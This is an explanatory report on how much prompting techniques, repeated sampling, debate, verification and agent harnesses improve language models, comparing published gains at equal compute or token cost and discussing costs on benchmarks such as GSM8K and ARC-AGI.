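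With gains this small, a chain of thought takes more compute per answer than a larger model that performs equally well without one. The appendix assumes that both models are trained on the same amount of text, so a CEG of 2 corresponds to a model twice the size, which needs twice as much compute to answer directly. If the smaller model's chain of thought is ten times as long as a direct answer, it takes five times as much compute as the larger model's direct answer.

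On the eighth test, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, the calculation gave a CEG of 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. When both models answered directly, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one, so the line sloped downwards and a higher score corresponded to a smaller model. A CEG that low would normally mean that the chain of thought did enormous harm, but they report that it raised the larger model's score by more than ten points.

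### When more training barely helps

A large CEG can mean that a technique is very good or that extra training does little to improve scores on that test. On puzzles that involve joining the last letters of two names, even the largest PaLM model scored only 7.6% when it answered directly. The 8-billion-parameter model beat that score with a chain of thought, which gives a CEG of over 67, but it still solved fewer than one in five of the puzzles.

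This problem particularly affects chain of thought. Wei and colleagues thought that the method helps most when the problem is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and scores rise only slowly with model size. Slowly rising scores also inflate the CEG, because a model would need much more training to gain even a few points. The CEG is therefore likely to be largest on the tasks where people most want to use a reasoning prompt.

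Any estimate more precise than a lower bound depends on the assumed shape of the trend. From the middle to the largest PaLM, the direct score on GSM8K rose by 8.3 points. If each further 8.7-fold increase in compute added another 8.3 points, the chain of thought would have a CEG of about 200 for the middle model and about 26,000 for the largest. But the score also nearly doubled with each step up in size, from 4.9% to 9.6% to 17.9%. If it kept growing at that rate, the CEGs would be about 50 and 55. Three scores are not enough to choose between these assumptions, and neither can hold for long, since a score can't exceed 100%.

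Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers. Assuming a straight line, they found that the extra training had a CEG of 5 on GSM8K and 1,700 on MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. When Minerva also answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the figures rose to 6 and 1,200,000. This voting method therefore multiplied the CEG by 1.2 on GSM8K and by about 700 on MATH. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these numbers were implausibly high and concluded that the real trend was probably not a straight line.

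For some tasks there is no trend, because the plain model can't attempt them. One scaffold in the survey connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment and had it plan and run chemical experiments, and another played the video game Minecraft. A language model that can only return text can't do either, however long it is trained, so C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues left out the CEG for these tasks and suggested comparing one scaffold with another instead. This is a serious gap for scaffolds, which are meant to make new kinds of task possible.

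### Do the gains multiply?

Davidson and colleagues think techniques for the same task are much more likely to overlap, so that each new one adds less, than to multiply each other's effects. They found too few studies of combinations to test this. If the five techniques in the first table did multiply each other's effects, using them all would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 1.2 million. For GPT-3, the result would be almost 19,000 times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

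Lifland and colleagues tried to fill the gap with judgement. In a March 2024 forecast for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI, they estimated how much more capable a model could become after it was released or stolen, as people found better ways to use it.

They first reduced the published gains to rough values for an "average task". For chain of thought they chose 3, a compromise between over 9 from PaLM and about 1.5 from the newer models. They then guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones and expressed the guess as an exponent, where 1 means the gains multiply fully and 0 means the new technique adds nothing. They gave chain of thought an exponent of 0.5 when combined with solved examples, which had a gain of 26, so the total gain from prompting was 26 × 3^0.5, or about 45.

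They combined the five categories of technique in a similar way. They kept the largest total as it was, raised the next to the power of 0.6, the one after that to the power of 0.6², and so on, then multiplied the results. For the last totals in their table, which run to October 2023, this formula gives about 45,000. Multiplying the five totals without exponents would give over 800 million, so the result depends mainly on the guessed exponents.

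On this basis, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the combined gain had grown about tenfold a year. Exponents from 0.3 to 0.8, which they also thought defensible, gave growth of 4 to 40 times a year.

One result suggested that gains can multiply. ReAct is a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as looking something up. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct added 9 points, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49. The combined gain was about the sum of the separate ones, so the techniques didn't overlap. When a straight line converts points into compute, adding points is the same as multiplying compute gains. Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct almost redundant. But this was a single test, and the line was based on only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

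The forecast also mixed gains from better techniques with gains from using more compute per answer. Lifland and colleagues meant to count only techniques that use at most 100 times the compute of a plain answer. But they calculated that LATS uses about 168 times as much, which its developers confirmed and which is roughly double the 80 in the earlier survey. Verification, at 200 times, also exceeded the limit. They acknowledged that part of the growth came from people using increasing compute per answer, and that growth would be slower if this compute were held fixed. They also knew they had missed some techniques, and assumed these errors would roughly cancel out.

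By the end of the project, they concluded that the CEG has "serious flaws", especially over long periods. A technique can improve a model a little beyond its usual level, but they thought it practically impossible for any technique to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended that researchers combine techniques on one fixed model and report the scores without converting them to training compute.

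A year later, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), Lifland listed the tenfold estimate again but advised taking it "very lightly". He also made a more direct comparison between successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. He estimated that, at equal training compute, newer generations improved by between 1 and 10 times a year in CEG terms, with a best guess of about 4. This method avoids guessing how techniques combine, but it includes every change Alibaba made to the models and their training data, so it can't show how much of the improvement a better prompt could have produced.

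## Do elaborate prompting methods beat repeated sampling at equal cost?

On problems with a single correct answer, elaborate prompting methods usually don't beat repeated sampling that uses the same number of tokens. A model that criticises its own work, or debates with copies of itself, often scores higher than the same model writing one chain of thought. But it also writes several times as much text, and extra attempts can raise accuracy without any criticism or debate. When researchers use the same number of tokens for independent attempts and return the most common answer, most of the advantage disappears. The clearest exceptions are methods with a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones, though revision has also done better in some tests with stronger models.

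### Methods that make a model write more

In Self-Refine, the model answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer, so three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls to the model instead of one. In Reflexion, the model judges whether each answer is correct. If it decides the answer is wrong, it writes a note on what may have gone wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. Best-of-N is a simpler method in which the model writes N solutions, then picks the one it rates most likely to be correct.

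Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured how many tokens such methods use. On GSM8K, a small open model called Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 72.0% with one chain of thought of about 292 tokens and 74.0% with a debate of about 2,539. The debate used nearly nine times as much text, and these scores don't measure how well the model would have done using that much text another way. An equal-cost comparison gives the competing methods the same inference compute. The 2023 estimates for LATS and verification, which both use far more compute than a plain answer, lacked this control.

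### Repeated sampling as the baseline

The simplest way to generate more text is to ask the model the same question several times. In self-consistency, a program samples several independent chains of thought and returns the most common final answer. It sets the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, above zero so that the chains differ. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 samples, which takes about 40 times as much text as a single sample, raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

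*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain with a simple probability model. It assumes that there are two possible answers and that each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd number of samples n, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If p is 0.6, a vote among five is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 21 about 83%. If p is 0.4, the figures are 32% and 17%. More samples make the most probable answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right, so voting helps when the right answer is the most probable one on most questions. With many possible answers, the right one can also win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

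Self-consistency works with any number of samples, so it has no single score to compare other methods with. Mirzaei therefore had the model answer each question 16 times and kept all the chains. To estimate the result of a vote among four, a program draws four of the 16 at random, takes their most common answer and adds up their lengths, then repeats this 200 times. Doing the same for other numbers from 1 to 16 gives a curve of accuracy against cost without generating any more text. If a method's cost falls between two points on the curve, Mirzaei draws a straight line between them. The true curve rises quickly and then flattens, so the line slightly underestimates the accuracy of voting.

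With repeated sampling, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on GSM8K rises from 70.1% with one sample (297 tokens) to 80.9% with all 16 (4,749 tokens). One of the methods compared with repeated sampling is "forced" Reflexion, Mirzaei's own version, which always makes three retries.

| Method | Tokens written per question | Score | Voting at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 292 | 72.0% | 70.1% |
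| Forced Reflexion | 1,197 | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| Self-Refine | 1,784 | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| Best-of-N (eight samples) | 2,369 | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| Debate | 2,539 | 74.0% | 79.2% |

Debate scored two points higher than a single chain of thought but about five points lower than voting. Self-Refine used six times as much text as a single chain of thought and got the same score.

### The 2024 comparison

Wang and colleagues had already argued that published gains often came from a larger budget. They compared self-consistency with six other strategies: debate, Reflexion, planning before solving, splitting a question into easier ones, feeding earlier answers back as hints, and Tree of Thoughts, in which the model rates several partial solutions and continues from the best. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three open models on mathematics, common sense and questions that combine several facts.

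In the main comparison with debate and Reflexion, each method could use at most 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency drew 20 samples, debate used 18 queries (six agents over three rounds), and Reflexion used 19 (ten attempts and nine reflections). At comparable budgets, self-consistency regularly scored higher than both, except on HotpotQA, where it did about as well. Planning first beat ordinary self-consistency on HotpotQA only when Wang and colleagues combined it with voting.

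The first round of a debate is the same as repeated sampling, since the agents haven't yet read each other's answers. In these experiments, the two methods' results diverged in the second round. The agents' answers became less varied with each round, so the final vote contained less independent evidence and the agents could settle on a shared mistake.

Reflexion has a different weakness. It depends on the model detecting its errors. When GPT-4 judged answers to GSM8K questions, it accepted 99% of the correct ones but detected only 16% of the wrong ones. On MATH it detected 46% of the wrong ones. In a small test, letting it reason before judging raised its overall accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.4%.

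The study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals or significance tests. Mirzaei estimates that a difference measured on so few questions has a margin of error of about 3 to 8 percentage points, even when both methods answer the same questions. Many of the differences between prompting methods are smaller than that.

### A comparison with margins of error

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, using 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. The seven methods were the five in the table, the original Reflexion, and planning before solving. Mirzaei ran all seven on the two smaller models, which makes 28 comparisons across the two tests, and only four on the largest, which adds eight more.

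No method was reliably better than voting at the same cost in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten results, all for Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or Best-of-N, were reliably worse, by 3.6 to 14.1 points, and the other 26 were inconclusive. "Reliably" means the result held after a statistical correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark, which makes a chance difference more likely. Only two results hold under a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. Since they must be the two with the smallest adjusted p-values, they are Best-of-N with the 3-billion-parameter model (−14.1 points) and forced Reflexion with the 7-billion-parameter model (−10.1), both on MATH-500. The 26 inconclusive results don't show that the methods are equal to voting, because the experiment could usually detect only differences of about five points or more.

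This is a preprint by a single author, and its counts are inconsistent. The abstract and results table give 36 comparisons and ten losses, while parts of the introduction and discussion give 28 comparisons and six losses. The lower counts match the two smaller models alone, so Mirzaei probably added the 7-billion-parameter results without updating all of the text. Mirzaei also found and reported a mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which scored Best-of-N by majority vote instead of by the model's choice and so made it look about as good as self-consistency.

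According to the abstract, all 18 comparisons involving self-inspection were negative. This count excludes the original Reflexion, which beat voting in both tests of the smallest model, though not reliably. That model had judged all its first answers correct, so it never reflected and produced only one chain of thought. Mirzaei made the forced version for this reason.

### Choosing or counting

The most informative test concerns Best-of-N, in which the model writes eight solutions and picks one. Mirzaei took the same eight solutions and chose the most common answer instead, so only the selection method differed.

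| Model and test | Model chooses | Counting | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 (−13.3 to −3.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 (−17.3 to −6.0) |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 (−10.7 to −0.7) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 (−24.0 to −11.3) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 (−5.3 to +0.7) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 (−4.7 to +2.0) |

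Choosing was clearly worse than counting for the two smaller models and not clearly different for the largest. The gap closed mainly because the largest model picked the most common answer more often. On GSM8K, the smallest model picked a different answer on 30 of the 150 questions, and the largest did so on eight. When the largest model's choice differed from the most common answer and one of the two was right, the model's choice was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Choosing beats counting only if that share is above 50%.

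The prompt may have hurt the results for choosing, since it told the model to reply with only the number of the best solution. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time. Mirzaei accepts that a more detailed prompt, or scoring each solution separately, might work better.

A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some long solutions to MATH-500 problems, which hurts a method with one attempt more than a vote in which other attempts may finish. Mirzaei reran the analysis on questions for which every method produced a readable answer. Best-of-N with the largest model then went from 2.4 points below voting to 2.7 above, and planning first with the 3-billion-parameter model went from 4.9 points above voting to 8.5 above. Both advantages were statistically significant. The excluded questions were generally longer and harder, so this analysis is also biased, but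 the finding that no method beats voting depends partly on how one treats unfinished answers.

### Debate with more models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate on 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compared a three-round debate among three agents, which produces nine answers, with a vote among nine independent samples. Averaged over four tests, a single answer scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote beat debate by 2.3 points on common-sense questions, and there was no clear difference on the other three tests.

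In debate, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one about twice as often as the reverse, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. But independent sampling worked at least as well for the same amount of generated text. Giving the agents different personalities through their prompts lowered accuracy. Teams of different models beat their best member on some tests, but a vote among samples from those models did so more often.

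Ferreira and colleagues also found a fault that had made debate look worse than it was. The transcript grew each round, and for some models it filled the space available for text, so the agents returned empty answers. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers allowed more space and by 0.06 afterwards.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) likewise attributes most of debate's reported gains to majority voting. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) gives the general reason that text from other agents uses up tokens an agent could use for its own reasoning. In its experiments, debate still beat one long chain of thought with the same number of written tokens, so debate may be a reasonable use of extra text, even though voting is generally at least as good.

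### When checking or revising helps

Voting helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer. In Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Wang and colleagues found that only 7.6% of GPT-4's individual attempts were right, and the most common answer from 100 samples was right for 17% of the puzzles. Tree of Thoughts solved 74%. In this game, the model can judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24 and drop a bad start early. When the researchers replaced these judgments with random ones, the method solved almost nothing.

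The result was less clear for GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues report that Tree of Thoughts did worse than sampling, but their figures show this only if a puzzle counts as solved when any attempt is right. By that measure, Tree of Thoughts solved 35% of puzzles and sampling solved 46%. When only the top answer counts, Tree of Thoughts solved 25% and sampling solved 4%.

Feedback from outside the model can also change the result, because it adds information that the sampled answers don't contain. Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when Wang and colleagues gave it an oracle that revealed whether each answer was correct. A user normally has no oracle for a mathematics problem, but a programmer can run tests on code.

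A trained verifier is another way to get a better judgement. Mirzaei cites a study in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to check its own answers, beat majority voting. But verification can take a lot of compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) notes that if a verifier writes out its reasoning and checks each of N solutions M times, generating and checking the solutions takes N × (1 + M) long chains. Eight solutions checked four times each therefore take 40 chains, instead of eight without checking. A verifier trained to return only a score needs one forward pass per solution.

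*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined the scores of many imperfect verifiers. Voting stopped improving at about 4 to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per question, while the combination kept improving up to 512 × 10¹⁸. The combination's best results were better than voting's, but took at least 64 times as much compute. A smaller verifier trained to imitate the combination kept most of the gain with 97.3% less compute.

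*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested ways to find flawed mathematical proofs while rejecting no more than 5% of the sound ones. With about 128,000 tokens per proof, counting both tokens read and tokens written, repeated votes on whether a proof was correct caught 41.4% of the flawed ones in one test set. Proposing specific errors and checking each of them caught 86.2%, or 94.8% with a trained checker. For questions about videos, however, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that verification helped only when voting still left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the original model and from a different family.

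Some revision methods have also done well without an outside check. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared independent samples with a sequence in which the model reviews and continues its earlier reasoning. The sequence did better in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME problems, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six sequential steps and 30.0% with six independent samples.

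The budgets matched only in that every step or sample could use up to 4,096 tokens. An independent sample that ran out of space gave no valid answer, whereas a sequence could carry on in the next step. This probably accounts for part of the gap. Each AIME set also has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In a separate test on science questions, Sharma and Chopra made one model use the full budget with both methods, and the sequence still scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher. Sharma and Chopra's models are much larger than Mirzaei's, so revision may become more useful as models improve.

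In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues had a model combine several attempts into one answer instead of voting. With a nominal budget of 24,000 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 80.0% on the 2024 AIME problems this way, five problems more than a vote among three attempts (63.3%). One long attempt scored 66.7%. Results for two weaker models were mixed, and the budget was a minimum, so the methods may not have used equal amounts of text. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop revising, reports that it at least matched the accuracy of a 20-sample vote on most of its tests, with 2 to 12 times fewer tokens.

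For an essay or a summary, no two samples are likely to be identical, so there is no most common answer to return. Mirzaei points out that Self-Refine's inventors largely had such tasks in mind, and that the method may well beat picking one sample at random. Ferreira and colleagues tried to extend the comparison to short biographies. Of the claims that judges could check, 55.6% were correct after debate and 64.6% in nine independent biographies. But they got the second figure by pooling the nine, and a reader who wants one biography would still need a way to choose or combine them.

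### What counts as equal cost

Researchers can match methods by the number of calls to the model, the tokens written, all tokens read and written, the price or the waiting time. The choice matters most for methods that read a lot of their own output. Ferreira and colleagues' debates and nine-sample votes produced the same number of answers, but their costs differed widely in other units:

| Unit | Cost of debate relative to nine samples |
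|---|---|
| Answers generated | 1× |
| Tokens written | 1.06× |
| Tokens read and written | 3.4× |
| Waiting time on the researchers' hardware | 1.6× |
| Price, if reading a token costs half as much as writing one | about 2.4× |

The price is an estimate from the token counts, based on OpenAI's ratio of input to output token prices for GPT-4 in August 2023 and the assumption that the nine samples used 0.3 input tokens for every output token.

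Comparing methods by number of calls tends to favour elaborate ones, because a call can be any length. In *MADIAVE* (2025), which extracts unstated product details, debate scored 87.91% and majority voting 86.69% with ten calls each. The paper warns that debate's gain may not justify the extra text. Wang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a strategy that writes four answers in every call. It beat self-consistency at an equal number of calls but never at an equal number of tokens.

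Counting only written tokens also favours methods that reread text. In Best-of-N, the model must read all eight solutions to pick one, but writes almost nothing when it does. Mirzaei reconstructed these prompts and found that Best-of-N read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for voting. Counting both read and written tokens increased the loss for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Sharma and Chopra's sequences also involve rereading. If six steps each use the full 4,096 tokens and the model rereads all earlier steps every time, it reads about 61,000 tokens to write 25,000, though caching can avoid much of this.

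Voting is usually faster than repeated criticism, because a service with enough chips can generate all the samples at once, while each round of criticism has to wait for the previous one. The advantage is smaller on a single machine, but still large. Mirzaei's processor generated about 5.2 times as many tokens per second with 32 requests at once as with one, so 32 samples would take roughly six times as long as one.

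Voting can also waste computing, since easy questions don't need several attempts. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models answer once, then used signals from that answer to decide whether to take a vote. They skipped 45 to 99% of the votes and saved 36 to 79% of the computing.

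## How much do prompts and scaffolds add to models trained to reason?

Asking a reasoning model to think step by step adds little or nothing, because its developers have already trained it to do that. Scaffolds can still add a lot. Some make better use of the computing a model already gets, and in the best-documented case the scaffold raised the score while lowering the cost. Others run one or more models many times on each problem, so their gains are expensive.

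### Changing the prompt

In June 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, from the Wharton School and elsewhere, tested the step-by-step request in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and put every question to eight models 25 times with each prompt. One prompt said "Think step by step", and another told the model to give just the answer, without explanation or thinking.

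The request generally raised the average accuracy of the five non-reasoning models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.7, while the smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Accuracy changed much less for the three reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The reasoning models also took 20 to 80% longer to respond, usually an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

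Most users of the ordinary models would probably see smaller gains than these, because the comparison prompt forbade any explanation. Meincke and colleagues report that many of the models wrote out some reasoning unasked when allowed to answer as they liked, and that asking them to reason then made little difference.

The repeated trials also showed that the request can make a model less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary model, answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 percentage points when it reasoned step by step. For the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share fell by 13.1 points. A small chance of error is enough to cause such drops, because a model that is right 98% of the time on a question has only a 60% chance of being right 25 times in a row.

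In 2022 the prompt worked because it made models write down steps they would otherwise have skipped. A reasoning model writes these steps anyway, and preventing it from doing so can be hard. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) found in *ReasonLab* that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of questions when they requested no reasoning, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off.

Preet and colleagues also checked whether a more elaborate prompt would do better. They tried eight prompts on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, about 4,300 questions in all, on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. Eight of the models answered without built-in reasoning, and four were open reasoning models from OpenAI and Alibaba.

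| Prompt | Eight models without built-in reasoning | Four reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 48.3% | 70.8% |
| Think step by step | 52.7% | 70.7% |
| Think step by step as a reliability engineer | 52.5% | 70.3% |
| Reason inductively, step by step | 52.2% | 70.7% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 52.9% | 70.3% |
| Write similar questions first | 53.0% | 70.5% |
| The plain prompt, repeated | 47.1% | 70.5% |
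| Write a background document first | 47.2% | 67.9% |

For the models without built-in reasoning, five prompts raised scores by about 4 to 5 points and did not differ significantly from each other. For the reasoning models, no prompt beat the plain one, and the only reliable effect was a 3-point loss from writing a background document. The reasoning models still got about 30% of the questions wrong, so they had room to improve.

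This fits the explanation that training has replaced the prompt, but the two columns also cover different models. A cleaner test would try every prompt on the same model with reasoning on and off. Preet and colleagues gave the commercial reasoning models only the plain prompt because they couldn't fix those services' settings. They also didn't adapt the prompts to each model, so tuned prompts might do better.

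One of their checks casts doubt on small differences between prompts in other papers. When a prompt tells the model to write similar questions first, the model also answers them, in the same format as its final answer. The prompt's measured accuracy changed by more than 30 points when the scoring program read the first answer instead of the last.

There is less evidence on the frontier models of 2026, but it suggests that wording can still matter for other reasons. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, a guide for life scientists, report small tests on a task they call protocol identification. Putting the task before the background material instead of after it raised the number of correct answers from none in ten attempts to all ten. With the material first, Claude Opus 4.6 got none right, Gemini 3.1 three and ChatGPT-5.4 one. Adding a self-reflection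 step raised these to nine, ten and three. The change for ChatGPT-5.4 could easily be chance, and results on one task are weak evidence about others, but the gains for Claude and Gemini are too large to dismiss. Self-reflection makes the model write more, whereas changing the order adds nothing to the cost of an answer. The order may help because the model then processes the material with the task already in its context.

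Putting less in the prompt sometimes helps. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Land tried prescribing steps, suggesting patterns to look for and requiring a strict output format, and found that more prescriptive prompts did worse on the hardest puzzles. He suspects that following the instructions takes effort that models could have put into the puzzle. Of nine formats for representing the grids in the prompt, plain comma-separated numbers worked best, and poor choices lost around 10% of performance. These are a developer's observations, without controlled scores for each prompt.

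Changing a sentence in a prompt takes little extra computing when it gives the model clearer information. Asking a model to think step by step is no longer a good example of this, because it makes reasoning models slower for little or no gain.

### Managing the same budget better

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions. The model has to play to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, and each level combines the game's rules in harder ways. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps some of the games semi-private. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, these games are for testing commercial models and are harder than the public ones.

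In September 2026, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

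A game can take hundreds of actions, spread over many requests. With the Standard harness, anything Astra worked out but didn't put in its notes is gone by the next request, so Astra may have to work it out again. The other harness avoids much of this repetition. Neither harness gives the model any extra information about the games.

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the results and the cost of a complete run for every level. *Schema* (2026), a paper on another system for these games, reports that there are 55 semi-private games. Dividing the cost of a run by 55 gives the cost per game, assuming that each run played every game once.

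| Reasoning effort | Standard: score, cost per game | Provider Adapter: score, cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $475 | 98.6%, $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

The Provider Adapter raised the score and cut the cost at every effort level. At maximum effort, it raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. Runs at higher effort also tended to cost less, perhaps because a model that thinks longer about each move needs fewer moves.

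Part of the difference in cost may come from games that Astra couldn't solve with the Standard harness and kept playing. ARC Prize's comparison of token use avoids this problem by including only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. In those, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the harness relies on documented features that any developer can use, so the one-time cost is small.

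So this is a cheap gain, though the scores may exaggerate its size. They don't measure the share of games won. For each level that the model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the model used, then squares the result. *Schema* gives the formula for a game with L levels, of which the model completes the first k:

score = the smaller of (1 + … + k) / (1 + … + L) and the sum over completed levels of l × min(1.15, (h/a)²) / (1 + … + L)

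Here l is the level number, h is the number of actions in the human baseline, and a is the number the model took. Later levels count for more, and the score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that completed every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline on each would score about 63%. Some of the gap between the harnesses could therefore come from extra actions rather than unsolved levels.

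ARC Prize also deliberately keeps the Standard harness minimal, so that it can compare models from different companies on the same terms. Developers who use OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations already get some or all of this gain. The gain depends on the task being long, because someone who asks a single question has no earlier reasoning to preserve.

The change of model mattered at least as much as the change of harness. TNW points out that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, 55 points less than Astra scored with the same harness. Many news stories, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different harness, and so attributed the effect of both changes to the model.

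Other results on the same test suggest that scaffolds matter, but they give less information about cost. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) used the 25 public games to separate the benefit of a better harness from the benefit of extra computing. It compared a fixed harness with versions that could change either their memory alone or their memory, skills and tools during a run, and reported clear benefits from letting the harness change. TNW also mentions a harness from Nvidia with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level. The cost isn't given and the measure of success is different, so it's impossible to tell whether that gain was cheap.

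Even the cheaper harness costs more than human players. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed, while Astra cost at least $315.

### Spending more on each problem

A larger reasoning budget sometimes helps because the starting budget is so small. When Preet and colleagues turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4, its accuracy rose from 61.2% to 73.9%, and it used an average of 590 reasoning tokens per question. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.1 points. Both comparisons used the prompt that asks for only the answer, so an ordinary reasoning prompt might have produced part of the gain.

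Raising the limit on reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four commercial models. But the models used only 7 to 20% of the higher limit, so the comparison didn't measure the effect of eight times as much reasoning.

Land's system for ARC-AGI-2 uses a much larger budget. For each puzzle, it collects up to 29 candidate solutions from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some come from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some from asking the model to write a program that transforms the grid. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there. Otherwise, three copies of GPT-5.2 each read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, then name a first and second choice. The system gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, then submits the two grids with the most points, since the test allows two guesses.

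In February 2026 ARC Prize announced that the system had scored 72.9% on the semi-private puzzles, the highest score on its verified leaderboard at the time. The table compares the system with the models it uses and with some alternatives. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro on its own comes from ARC Prize (2025), and the others come from Land's paper.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
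| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 43.3% | $1.39 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

The 54.0% score belongs to a scaffold by the company Poetiq that repeatedly improves Gemini 3 Pro's solutions, though Land's abstract lists it as the model's score on its own. The scaffold added 23 points at about 38 times the cost.

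Land's system scored 20 points higher than the best of its component models but cost about 20 times as much. GPT-5.2 alone cost about $3.60 for each puzzle it solved, while each additional puzzle that Land's system solved cost about $185. On the public puzzles, the system cost less, at $19.69 per task, and scored 76.1%. The true cost may be lower than the semi-private run suggests, because Land thinks that run cost more mainly due to the many requests to the models that failed and had to be repeated. Even $19.69 per task would be ten times the cost of GPT-5.2.

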